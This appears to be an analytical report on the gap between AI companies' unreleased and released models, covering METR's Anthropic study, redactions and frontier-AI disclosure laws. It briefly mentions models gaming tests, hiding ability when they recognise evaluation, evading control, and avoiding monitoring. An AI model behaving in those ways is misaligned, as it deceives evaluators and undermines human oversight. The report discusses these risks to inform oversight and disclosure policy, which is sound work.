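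Companies gain commercially from appearing far ahead, because an impressive unreleased model can attract investors and persuade customers to stay for the next release. The Decoder predicted in March that both companies would time the release of their strongest models around their planned stock-market listings. It also reported that Altman had promised OpenAI's staff that a coming model, codenamed Spud, could "really accelerate the economy". Outsiders could not use that promise to compare Spud with a released model.

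Companies also have reasons to play down a lead. Customers may put off buying if they know that a much better model is coming, and competitors can learn from details of how it works. Evidence that a model is powerful and hard to control can bring regulation or frighten investors. After the Axios report, several Democratic politicians in the United States called for more oversight of AI companies, according to International Business Times' *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price in early trading the same day, although one day's trading cannot show that the report caused the fall.

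It is hard to infer a motive from the timing of the Riemann proof's announcement. Alpöge found the proof late on 15 November, asked Amodei whether he could announce it, and published it five days later, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. The announcement came too late to raise the offering price, though publishing so soon after the listing could look like promotion. Alpöge wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" and rejected the cynical reading. He did not explain the constraint, and Anthropic declined to comment.

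## Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models

An outside evaluator can check a company's claims about its unreleased models if the company shares the models or its records of them. The company usually keeps some control over what the evaluator may publish. METR's study of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, is the fullest example so far. It puts released and unreleased Claude models on the same scale.

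### What Anthropic showed METR

METR's staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts their effort at the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, or roughly half a year's work for one person. The staff wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether anything was likely to slow it down.

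Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for internal models, with sample tasks and records of how much compute the models used on them. According to METR's list, quoted by thezvi, Anthropic also shared the history of efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, figures for training compute and headcount, staff surveys, and internal documents on research that AI did by itself. METR also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

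Most of this evidence is Anthropic's own data, including the scores that METR independently analysed. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), a Chinese article on the study, nobody outside the company had yet tested Model 4, the newest of the unreleased models. If Anthropic had tested Model 4 with a better harness than its older models, METR would have had to notice this in the records.

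### Model 4's lead over released Claude models

Model 4 scored 178.6 points on Anthropic's own index, AECI, according to 凤凰网's report of METR's figures. Opus 5.5, which Anthropic had released in September, scored 174.5, and Mythos 5.1 scored 172.5. Model 4 was therefore 4.1 points ahead of the best released Claude model when METR finished its work. dprkay read smaller leads of 1.6 to 1.7 points from METR's chart for Model 2 and an early version of Model 3.

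The table converts these leads into weeks at several rates of progress. METR's central estimate is that Anthropic's scores have risen by 29 points a year since October 2025, up from 15 points a year before then. Two rows use the ends of METR's 95% confidence interval for the speed-up, which are 1.5 and 2.8 times the earlier rate.

| Assumed pace | Points a year | Model 4's lead (4.1 points) | Lead of Model 2 and early Model 3 (about 1.65 points) |
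|---|---|---|---|
| Rate before October 2025 | 15 | 14 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Low end of METR's interval | 22.5 | 10 weeks | 4 weeks |
| METR's central estimate | 29 | 7 weeks | 3 weeks |
| High end of METR's interval | 42 | 5 weeks | 2 weeks |

The best estimate of Model 4's lead over public models is seven weeks. That is much shorter than talk of far more capable secret models would suggest, but the scores probably don't measure the whole difference.

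Part of the problem is that Anthropic's tests are becoming too easy. Model 4 scored above 50% on all 15 benchmarks it was tested on, so on the ECI's scale its capability exceeds the difficulty of every one. Its score depends on the remaining hard tasks, and 凤凰网 reports that METR found some of these, in three of the benchmarks, to be broken or far too hard. Without those three benchmarks, Model 4's score rises by 1.1 points to 179.7. If Opus 5.5's score stayed the same, the lead would grow from seven weeks to nine. Opus 5.5's score might also rise, and the lead would then grow by less.

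The computing budget also affects the comparison. Model 4 read 2.5 million tokens and wrote more than 70,000 on an average task, and it read about ten million on coding tasks. 凤凰网 adds that even these budgets didn't bring out the model's full ability. The researcher Peter Wildeford, quoted by thezvi, loosely estimates that the companies run their models with 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. If he is even roughly right, Anthropic's staff could do much more than the public with the same model. A 4.1-point difference between two models doesn't include that advantage.

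The lead is also measured only against other Claude models. A rival's released model could have been closer to Model 4 than Opus 5.5 was, as GPT-5.4 was to Mythos Preview in mathematics.

The figure soon went out of date. In the second week of November, Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which use the same underlying model, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches powerful new models ahead of Wall Street debut*. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which blocks most requests about hacking and biology, while Mythos 5.2 has fewer restrictions and is available only to vetted organisations. If the underlying model was a later version of Model 4, the public waited only weeks for it. If not, Model 4 may have stayed ahead of public models for longer, or Anthropic may have replaced it without ever selling it.

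### A single jump or a faster pace

METR spent more of the study on how fast the scores were rising than on the size of the lead. It estimated that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after 7 October 2025 as before, but a ratio like this depends heavily on the date chosen to split the data.

Anthropic's April 2026 analysis of Mythos Preview shows how much the estimated speedup depends on where the new period begins. When Anthropic split the data at Opus 4.5, growth went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. When it split data for the same models at Opus 4.6, growth went from 15.7 points a year to 67.4, or 4.28 times as fast.

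A simplified calculation explains most of the difference. Anthropic later put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above a trend line that rose by 13.6 points a year through its earlier frontier models. If every earlier model lay exactly on that line, the extra 5.8 points must have been gained between the chosen break and the release of Mythos Preview on 7 April, so a later break makes the growth look steeper.

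| Break placed at | Days until Mythos Preview | Growth after the break, points a year | Ratio to earlier growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's date, 7 October 2025 | 182 | 25.2 | 1.9 |
| Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | 134 | 29.4 | 2.2 |
| Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | 61 | 48.3 | 3.6 |

The first row gives the same ratio as METR's study, although this calculation includes only a single jump. A ratio of 1.9 in April would therefore have been weak evidence that progress had permanently sped up. Todd looked at the quick succession of Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and concluded that it was too early to tell. Anthropic's next release, Opus 4.7, supported his caution because it was about 1.0 point above the old line, within the usual error.

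Scores from later models can settle whether Mythos was a single jump or Anthropic is now developing models faster. After a single jump, scores should rise at the old pace from a higher starting point. Faster development should instead put them further and further above the old trend line. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic had suggested a single jump caused by new tools and new ways of testing.

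To test this, METR fitted one forecast of each kind to the scores of Mythos 5 and earlier models, then compared the forecasts with the scores of the newest models, Model 2, Model 3, Opus 5.5 and Model 4. The forecast with a lasting speed-up missed by 1.9 points and the one with a single jump missed by 3.9, according to 凤凰网. METR also repeated the test on many random resamples of the data, and the forecast with a lasting speed-up was more accurate in 81% of them.

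Three of the four models in that test were unreleased, so an outsider without access to them could not have run it. The unreleased models affected the estimated rate less, since METR's 1.9 is only a little above the 1.7 in the Haiku 5.5 system card. According to thezvi, the Opus 5.5 card had given a speed-up of 1.5 times or more.

The test is not conclusive, because it covers only about four months, and in that time a trend of 29 points a year gets less than 5 points ahead of a trend of 15. The single-jump explanation also did better in about a fifth of the resamples. dprkay prefers a mixture of the two explanations, in which growth after the jump is 1.63 times the earlier pace. That would make the speed-up real but smaller than METR's central estimate.

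Bot Mutiny reports that METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times when METR varied its method, and came to 1.4 when it included other developers' models. METR offered two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, making its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. METR did not settle which explanation is right, and the answer affects how far the result applies to the rest of the industry.

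METR concludes overall that Anthropic is improving its models at around twice the earlier rate, and would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. This range is a judgement based on the interviews, the surveys, AECI and evidence that readers can't see, not a statistical interval. Most of the METR staff on the project agreed with the conclusion, but some disagreement remained, according to a German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, where a computer or a marking scheme can check the answer.

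METR lists reasons why its estimate of the speed-up could be wrong in either direction. The estimate may be too high because AECI favours tasks that are easy to check, or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. It may be too low because some growth rates have risen again recently, and because AECI has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

### Where the speed-up came from

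Anthropic's training compute grew more slowly after October 2025 than before, 凤凰网 reports, while the scores rose faster. Outsiders who tracked only the company's chips would have expected the scores to rise more slowly. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, mainly by helping researchers, and that the rest comes from causes such as a larger staff. It calls this figure very uncertain and thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

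If METR is right, Anthropic benefits from an unreleased model before any customer does, because its researchers can use the model to build the next one. Delaying a release then keeps the model from the public without slowing the company's own work.

Staff surveys suggest a much larger difference between models than AECI does. In spring 2025, Anthropic's employees reported that Claude made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They estimated about 5 times with Mythos 5 in June 2026 and about 12 times with Model 4 in October. If these estimates are accurate, Model 4 made them more than twice as productive as Mythos 5 had four months earlier.

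METR treated these answers as very weak evidence. They came from informal polls on the company's Slack, and employees probably gave them little thought. The answers were also given on different dates, and by October staff had learned to direct many copies of Claude at once, so part of the rise may reflect better working habits.

Even an accurate figure for individuals would not apply to the whole company. One researcher told METR that Claude had cut the time from an idea to a working experiment by 80%, and that only ideas and computing power now limited their work. Suppose a project spends half its time on coding and half on waiting for chips and deciding what to try. If coding becomes 12 times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 54% as long as before, so it is 1.8 times as fast. A twelvefold gain for individuals is therefore compatible with a doubling for the company, though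 this doesn't show that either figure is right.

### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic could remove anything in it that wasn't already public. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, to show how far the redactions went.

According to 凤凰网, the missing material includes a table forecasting the scores of Anthropic's coming models and all of the accompanying analysis. thezvi notes that Anthropic also removed the analysis of bottlenecks, the shortages of data, computing or ideas that could slow progress. METR publicly concluded that it saw no sign of a significant bottleneck in the next 12 months. Readers can't tell how strong that conclusion is, and METR itself isn't confident in it because its understanding changed several times as more data arrived.

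The forecast table would have been the most useful for measuring the private lead, because outsiders could have compared each new release with what Anthropic expected to have internally by the same date.

METR accepts that the redactions weaken its report. In the German text on uncutnews.ch, it writes that the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than would be ideal for questions this important. Much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another evaluator could have reached a different conclusion from the same documents. Outsiders can still check a little of METR's work. For example, dprkay redrew its chart with different trend lines, but had to take the scores as given.

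In the statement ETV Bharat carried, McCandlish said METR had been completely free to form its own conclusions, and that many of them matched his. He gave commercial sensitivity and the danger of speeding up other developers as reasons for the redactions. He called the redactions a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing.

The safety argument for removing material is reasonable for details of training methods. It is weaker for the scores of future models, because a competitor could learn from them how fast Anthropic expects to move but not how to keep up. Only Anthropic and METR know how much of each was removed.

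The evidence METR's team saw at Anthropic changed their minds, which makes it less likely that they found what they had hoped to find. thezvi points out that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that one of its researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

### Two versions of one risk report

METR could show the effect of secrecy more precisely in a companion study because it had both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August Risk Report. The public version stated that AI was making Anthropic's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. The report's writers thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true figure was above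 2.

METR used numbers in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public version said "less than two", and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better. The public wording was consistent with the calculated figure, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3 as easily as 1.97.

A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic uses it as an early-warning threshold in its safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed this threshold. Someone with only the public version would have had little reason to suspect this.

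McCandlish wrote on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own report "in the coming weeks" on the speed of its progress, where it stands against its safety policy, and new security measures. Ajeya Cotra of METR had compared the policy with METR's findings and thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration". 凤凰网 reported that Anthropic also added a warning to its stock-market prospectus that, by its internal estimates, future models would soon speed up its research enough to do two years' work in one. The warning differs from METR's finding mainly in timing, since METR thinks Anthropic had probably reached that speed by October.

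### Four companies in one exercise

A study of one company can't show how capable the best models are, because another company may have a better unreleased one. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models in February and March 2026 for its Frontier Risk Report. The public report came out on 19 May, according to METR's *Featured Research*.

The companies also let METR read the models' written chain of thought. This helps measure capability as well as safety, because a tester who can read the reasoning is more likely to notice when a model has gamed a test instead of solving it.

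METR wrote a private report for each company, based on its own tests and evidence the company had shared. According to METR's account of the terms, reproduced in Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, each company could decide which non-public evidence METR was allowed to disclose, but none had editorial control over the public report. Anthropic's right to redact the November study worked in much the same way, letting the company limit the evidence readers saw while METR published its own conclusions.

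The public report examined whether AI agents inside the companies might intentionally cause harm. It did not measure how far the companies' internal models were ahead of their products, but the method would suit that purpose well. If one evaluator gave the same tasks to the best internal model and the best released model at all four companies, it could measure each company's private lead and identify the best model overall. The evaluator could publish only the difference in scores, without the models' names or designs. Companies might accept this more easily than releasing full internal results, although a large lead would still interest investors and rivals.

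METR also surveyed 349 researchers, engineers and managers between February and April about how they use AI tools at work. The survey covered many more people than the interviews at Anthropic, but like the Slack polls, it relies on people's own estimates of how much a tool has sped them up, which tend to be poor.

### Tests shortly before release

Evaluators more often get access to a single model that the company is about to sell. METR's list of assessments includes one of Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026. Anthropic released the model that day, so METR must have begun its work earlier.

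Governments run similar tests. In late 2024 the British and American institutes now called AISI and CAISI published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had tested before release and compared with models already on sale. This is close to an ideal measurement of the gap for one model, because the same testers gave the same tasks to the unreleased model and to public ones. However, the institutes published both evaluations after the models went on sale, when the gap they had measured had already closed.

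A company chooses when to submit a model and which version to send. A pre-release test therefore does not measure models that the company never intends to sell, or newer ones still in training. For example, an evaluator who had tested only Opus 5.5 in September would have reported an AECI score of 174.5, while Anthropic already had or was about to finish a model with a score of 178.6.

Short access also tends to make the measured gap too small. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a time-horizon estimate, and elicitation can take longer with a model that nobody outside the company has used. If testers run out of time before they find a good harness, they will underestimate the unreleased model while comparing it with released models they know well.

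### Evaluators who stay

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, a more lasting form of access. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

McCandlish distinguished the METR study from this commitment because the study had begun well before it. On 5 November he presented the study as an illustration of why embedded evaluators are a good idea, but he did not name the evaluators or give a starting date for them. KSL reported his statement the same day and described them as evaluators that the company "is welcoming".

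Continuous access would solve the timing problem. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, and the public first saw its scores on 5 November, at least 97 days later. At METR's estimated pace, Anthropic's models gain nearly 8 AECI points in that time, almost twice Model 4's lead over Opus 5.5. An embedded evaluator could have recorded the gap in July and again whenever Anthropic finished or released a model.

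A small team could do this work. METR's study took about 27 weeks of one person's time. Repeating it every three months at four companies would take between eight and nine full-time staff, or fewer if they measured only the gap and didn't study the causes of the acceleration.

The terms of access would still determine what the public learned. An embedded evaluator who needs the company's permission to publish each score could know the gap every week and be unable to report it. Evaluators who spend months among a company's staff may also come to share its outlook, or avoid criticism for fear of losing access. METR's right to disclose that redactions exist partly protects against the first problem. A fixed publication schedule would protect against it better, because a company could hide a sudden increase in its private lead only by missing a publicly known date.

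## What disclosure rules require and what researchers propose

METR saw Anthropic's unreleased models because Anthropic agreed to show them. Most disclosure about such models is voluntary, but Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn companies' safety practices into legal requirements. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have rules that apply to unreleased models to some extent. These rules are meant to control risk, and none requires a company to publish how much more capable its unreleased models are than its released ones.

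### Three similar state laws

California's SB 53 followed a broader bill that the state's governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly calls SB 53's approach "very light-touch" and says it relies on transparency. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). According to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and the act applies from 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three acts amount to a national standard because developers will operate their models in all three states.

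The text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The strictest requirements apply to "large frontier developers", which had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and how they protect the weights of unreleased models.

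A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model. The report gives the release date, the intended uses and any restrictions, and large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. Deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it, so giving METR a model to test is not deployment. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview probably was deployment, since the partners used the model to repair software. OpenAI does not have to publish a transparency report for its unreleased mathematics model as long as only OpenAI uses it.

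A large developer must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are exempt from public-records law. A risk is catastrophic if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, through weapons, autonomous crime or a model that evades control. A company could therefore comply without telling the state that its unreleased model is much better at mathematics than its public ones, unless this affected one of those risks.

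California and New York differ mainly in how they identify the developers their laws cover and how quickly those developers must report safety incidents. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires large developers to register with a new office, which will publish a list of them. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Earlier drafts included outside audits and whistleblower protections, but legislators dropped both, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

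Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) identifies Illinois's SB 315 as the first US law to require audits of large AI developers. The bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to view them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

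The auditor checks whether the company has followed the act, not how capable its models are. Since the act covers internal use, the auditor will probably have to read the company's assessments of unreleased models. The auditor could learn from them that a model is far more capable than any on sale, but publish only that the company had assessed the model properly.

### Europe's rules

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. A code of practice, published three weeks earlier, explains how developers who sign it can comply. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission must publish a list of such models.

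It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers unreleased models, because its duties apply to models placed "on the market". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point to Recital 97, one of the Act's explanatory notes, as a basis for covering some of them. The recital treats a model as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service, which the Act defines to include a company's "own use". Companies normally have to connect an internal model to tools and data before it is useful, so Kwon and Casper think most internal models in regular use would count. The recital also exempts some purely internal processes, but says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. How these provisions apply to internal models remains untested.

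Developers who sign the code give the EU's AI Office a safety framework and, for each model placed on the market, a detailed report with test results. For internal models, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the framework. This seems inconsistent with their reading of Recital 97, under which internal models can count as being on the market and so should need the detailed report too. If regulators enforced that broader reading, the AI Office would get better evidence about unreleased models than any of the three states would.

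| Law | Applies from | What the public gets | What only the regulator gets | Is an unreleased model covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report when a model is deployed | Summaries of internal-use risk, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | Yes, but the details are confidential |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | As in California, plus a list of large developers | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | Yes, but the details are confidential |
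| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | As in California, plus an audit summary and redacted audit report | As in New York | Yes, and auditors can see the documents |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025 | List of models with systemic risk; shortened framework and model report where needed to manage that risk | Notice of crossing 10²⁵ FLOP; full framework and model report; reports of serious incidents | Probably, if the company uses it in the EU |

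The public could eventually learn more from the states' annual reports. California's will contain anonymised information about safety incidents but not about the internal-use summaries. Agencies in New York and Illinois may include anything they consider relevant to the safety of frontier models, so either agency could publish a general finding about unreleased models if it revealed no trade secrets. New York's first report is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029.

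### What crossing a threshold reveals

At the rates used earlier for a cluster of 100,000 H100 chips, a training run would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days and 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days. GPT-4, trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below the American one. Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above both.

A regulator who learns that a model has crossed 10²⁶ FLOP knows only the minimum compute used to train it. The law treats a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP the same as one trained with 1.3 × 10²⁷, the informal figure for the largest model of 2026. Under the assumptions used earlier to convert compute into capability, this twelvefold difference could amount to between 6 and 13 ECI points.

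The public learns even less, because the state laws don't require developers to publish a model's training compute, and New York's list will name companies rather than models. A company joins that list when it has trained or started to train one frontier model and earns enough revenue, so training a second, much better model doesn't change the list. Only the EU's list names individual models, so it could in principle reveal one before its release.

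A fixed compute threshold also covers less of the frontier as training methods improve. Even at the lowest estimate of efficiency gains, matching a 10²⁶-FLOP model a year later would take only 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The three state laws count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, but don't mention the compute used to train a teacher model. A company might therefore distil a large model into a capable smaller one that falls below the threshold.

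California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions. Among other factors, it must consider whether people outside the company can verify that a model is covered, which they often can't do at present.

### A model kept inside for six months

Kwon and Casper identify three gaps in the rules for internal models. The rules don't make clear when internal use becomes regulated, assessments at fixed times miss continuous changes, and regulators depend on companies to tell them which internal models exist. They examined the EU rules, SB 53, the RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, but wrote before Illinois passed its act.

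A hypothetical case shows how the gaps would combine. A large developer based in California, with an office in New York, finishes training a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP on 1 February 2028. Only its staff use the model, for coding and research, until the company releases it on 1 August.

The company must review its risk assessments before it uses the model "extensively" within the company. No state law defines that word. If 50 engineers use the model in February and 2,000 in May, the company could argue that extensive use began in May. The duty to send summaries doesn't depend on how extensively the model is used, so California should hear about any risk assessment sooner. But the duty covers only assessments the company makes, and its own framework largely determines when it has to make one.

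On a quarterly schedule, the company sends summaries at the end of March and the end of June. Between them, it might keep training the model on its own code and give it new tools every week. The March summary is three months old when the next one arrives, and at the pace METR estimated for Anthropic, a company's models gain about 7 AECI points in that time. The company decides which changes are large enough to need a new disclosure, so it could classify each weekly change as minor even if they add up to a large one.

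Officials would find it hard to check either summary. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require the underlying test data, and Kwon and Casper found no independent way to verify the summaries. Illinois's auditor could provide some of this checking, but comes only once a year and might see a model's records only after the model is released. Employees could also report concerns, and California protects staff who handle safety incidents if they disclose a serious danger or a breach of the law. However, a large capability lead alone is neither of these.

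In Europe, coverage depends on where the staff work. On Kwon and Casper's reading, the Act would probably cover the model if engineers in Paris use it, but the case for coverage is much weaker if the company limits the model to its American offices. New York's law is similarly limited to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the federal bill that Kwon and Casper studied, would have let officials request code, training data and model weights. But officials would have had to know whom to ask, and the bill's main penalty applied only when a developer released a model without complying, so the bill would have added little during these six months.

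On 1 August the company publishes a transparency report. It must include the release date, but it doesn't have to include the dates when training ended and when staff began using the model. So even after release, readers couldn't tell from the required documents that the company had held the model for six months. Adding those two dates would give researchers a complete record of release delays and reveal very little about how the company built the model.

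Kwon and Casper list possible remedies without choosing between them. Lawmakers could base duties on what a model does, such as doing work that a company relies on, or on the total compute it has used to produce answers. A company can't easily disguise total compute, although heavy use doesn't always mean high risk. Regulators could also require the test data behind each summary. This last change would help most in measuring the gap, because officials could compare the scores with those of released models.

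### A list of questions for companies

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes specific questions that companies should answer about models that do "privileged tasks" internally, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining key infrastructure. The questions cover released models as well as unreleased ones, because a public model with access to a company's training systems can also do damage there. Measuring the private lead would therefore require each answer to specify whether it describes a released or an unreleased model.

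The questions about capabilities are the most useful for measuring the gap. Companies would explain how their internal models relate to public ones, for example as fine-tuned or distilled versions. They would give scores on a few benchmarks relevant to automating AI research, such as RE-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, and describe broadly where internal models are ahead. They would also report what share of their internal AI use, measured in tokens or computing time, goes to these models.

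Benchmark scores would allow a direct comparison with the public frontier, as Mythos Preview's did in April 2026. The share of internal use is a weaker indicator. A rise from 10% to 60% in a quarter would probably mean that staff found a new model much more useful, but the company might just have given more people access.

To report usage, companies would list the tasks their models do and how long the models work without human direction, from seconds to days. They would also state what share of changes to the training process human experts review. An increase from minutes of independent work to days would suggest a more capable model, although it could also mean that the company had become less cautious. Companies already disclose some of this information. Anthropic, for example, has written that its staff used Mythos Preview widely late in its development.

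The questions about safety mitigations cover how a company monitors its models, whether it has tried to defeat its own safeguards, and how the models score on misalignment tests. One of these tests checks whether a model recognises that it is being evaluated. Such a model might hide some of its ability, so the result would help readers judge the benchmark scores.

Governance covers prohibited uses, staff rules, how often the company reviews them, and roughly how many employees can use each model. These answers contain little information about capability, but they might help establish dates. Anthropic disclosed that it set aside 24 hours to test Mythos Preview's alignment before wide internal use. A company that describes such a step could also give its date.

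Charnock and colleagues propose that companies write a new report after every significant change in internal use or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They prefer regular reports to sections in system cards, because a system card appears only when a company releases a model. For companies that can't answer everything, they suggest starting with four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for, how internal models' capabilities differ from public ones, what safeguards are in place, and how much of the training process humans review.

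They considered asking how long each model had been in internal use and what length of task it handled, but gave these questions lower priority. That is reasonable for a safety framework, but the answers would help measure the gap. The first would give a minimum for the release delay, and the second could be compared with the time horizons of public models.

### Competitors, security and cost

Companies' most obvious objection is that rivals would learn from the reports. News of a related model could reveal a pretraining run long before its release, and competitors could speed up their own work if they saw a sudden rise in a company's internal computing. Charnock and colleagues answer that companies can tell auditors and regulators first and the public after a short delay, and can publish rounded or relative figures. For example, a company might report that internal models' share of its AI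 use had doubled, without giving the number of tokens.

These answers protect companies but leave the public with less information. A score withheld until a model's release comes too late to show the current gap. Charnock and colleagues would share figures that might encourage a race only with regulators or with outsiders bound by confidentiality agreements. The figures that show the largest private lead are the most likely to encourage a race, so the public would be least likely to see them.

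The security objection applies mainly to disclosing safeguards. Describing in detail how a company monitors its models could help an attacker, or a misaligned model, avoid detection. Charnock and colleagues propose sharing such details only with trusted outsiders, which they note can improve security. When METR's David Rein spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, he found several new weaknesses. Publishing a score on a public benchmark is much less risky, so this objection is a poor reason to withhold it.

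The work required is harder to judge, because Charnock and colleagues did not estimate staff time. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a company lists its internal models and sets up a process. RE-Bench and SWE-bench Pro are difficult to run reliably, but leading companies already run them for new releases. The state laws also require quarterly summaries, which companies could shorten and publish.

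A more serious problem is that outsiders can't check a report without access to the models. Charnock and colleagues concede this, but think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, since a written record could later be used against them. California can also fine companies up to $1 million for each violation, including materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That is a small sum for a company that spends billions on computing. A company can also use careful wording to avoid false statements while telling readers little, as Anthropic did in the public version of its August Risk Report. Embedded evaluators could check the reports if they were free to publish what they found.

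New York could adopt parts of the proposal without passing another law, because the RAISE Act allows its new office to consider further reporting or publication requirements that promote safety and transparency. If the office asked companies how their internal models differ from public ones and published even an approximate answer, the public would have its first regular official evidence about the gap.

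### What a transparency score measures

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they already disclose. Its researchers check each company against 100 indicators, such as whether it reveals the source of its training data or the compute it used, and award a point for each one it satisfies, even if the information reflects poorly on the company.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports an average company score of 40 out of 100, compared with 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the drop from 2024 may reflect changes in the index, since the researchers introduced new indicators and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Companies were especially secretive about training data, training compute, and how people use their models after release.

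IBM scored 95 for transparency, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Yet IBM's models have never held the ECI record, and xAI had trained Grok-3 with more compute than almost any other model known at the time. Ranking companies by transparency would therefore be a very misleading way to judge which had the most capable models.

The index also assesses each company's flagship released model. A company could earn 100 points by answering every question about that model while using a much better one internally, and its score wouldn't change if the gap between the two grew. A falling average score still makes the gap harder to measure, because researchers have less information about the public models they would compare with an unreleased one.

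## What can be inferred without inside access

No law yet requires companies to publish test scores for unreleased models, and few evaluators ever see these models. Everyone else has to infer the gap between released and unreleased models from what companies have demonstrated, what their resources allow and how fast models improve.

### Floors and ceilings

A verified demonstration sets a lower bound on what a private model can do, but not on its lead over released models. Once mathematicians had checked the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, outsiders knew that Alpöge and an internal Claude could produce it together. A later failure by the same model on an easier problem would show that it is unreliable but would not invalidate the proof.

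A demonstration cannot set an upper limit on a company's private capability, because the company may have a better model than the one it has shown. An upper limit has to come from assumptions about how much compute the company could have used, how far ahead its secret methods are, and how much both affect scores.

Suppose a company's best unreleased model used at most three times the compute of the best public one, and its methods were six months ahead. The table converts both advantages into ECI points, using the same assumptions as the earlier section on training compute.

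| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Points from three times the compute | Points from methods six months ahead | Ceiling | Ceiling if methods are 12 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 6 | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 60 times | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

The ceiling of 8 or 9 points equals seven or eight months of progress. It depends much more on the company's head start in methods, which no outsider can check, than on the disputed rate of efficiency gains, which barely affects it.

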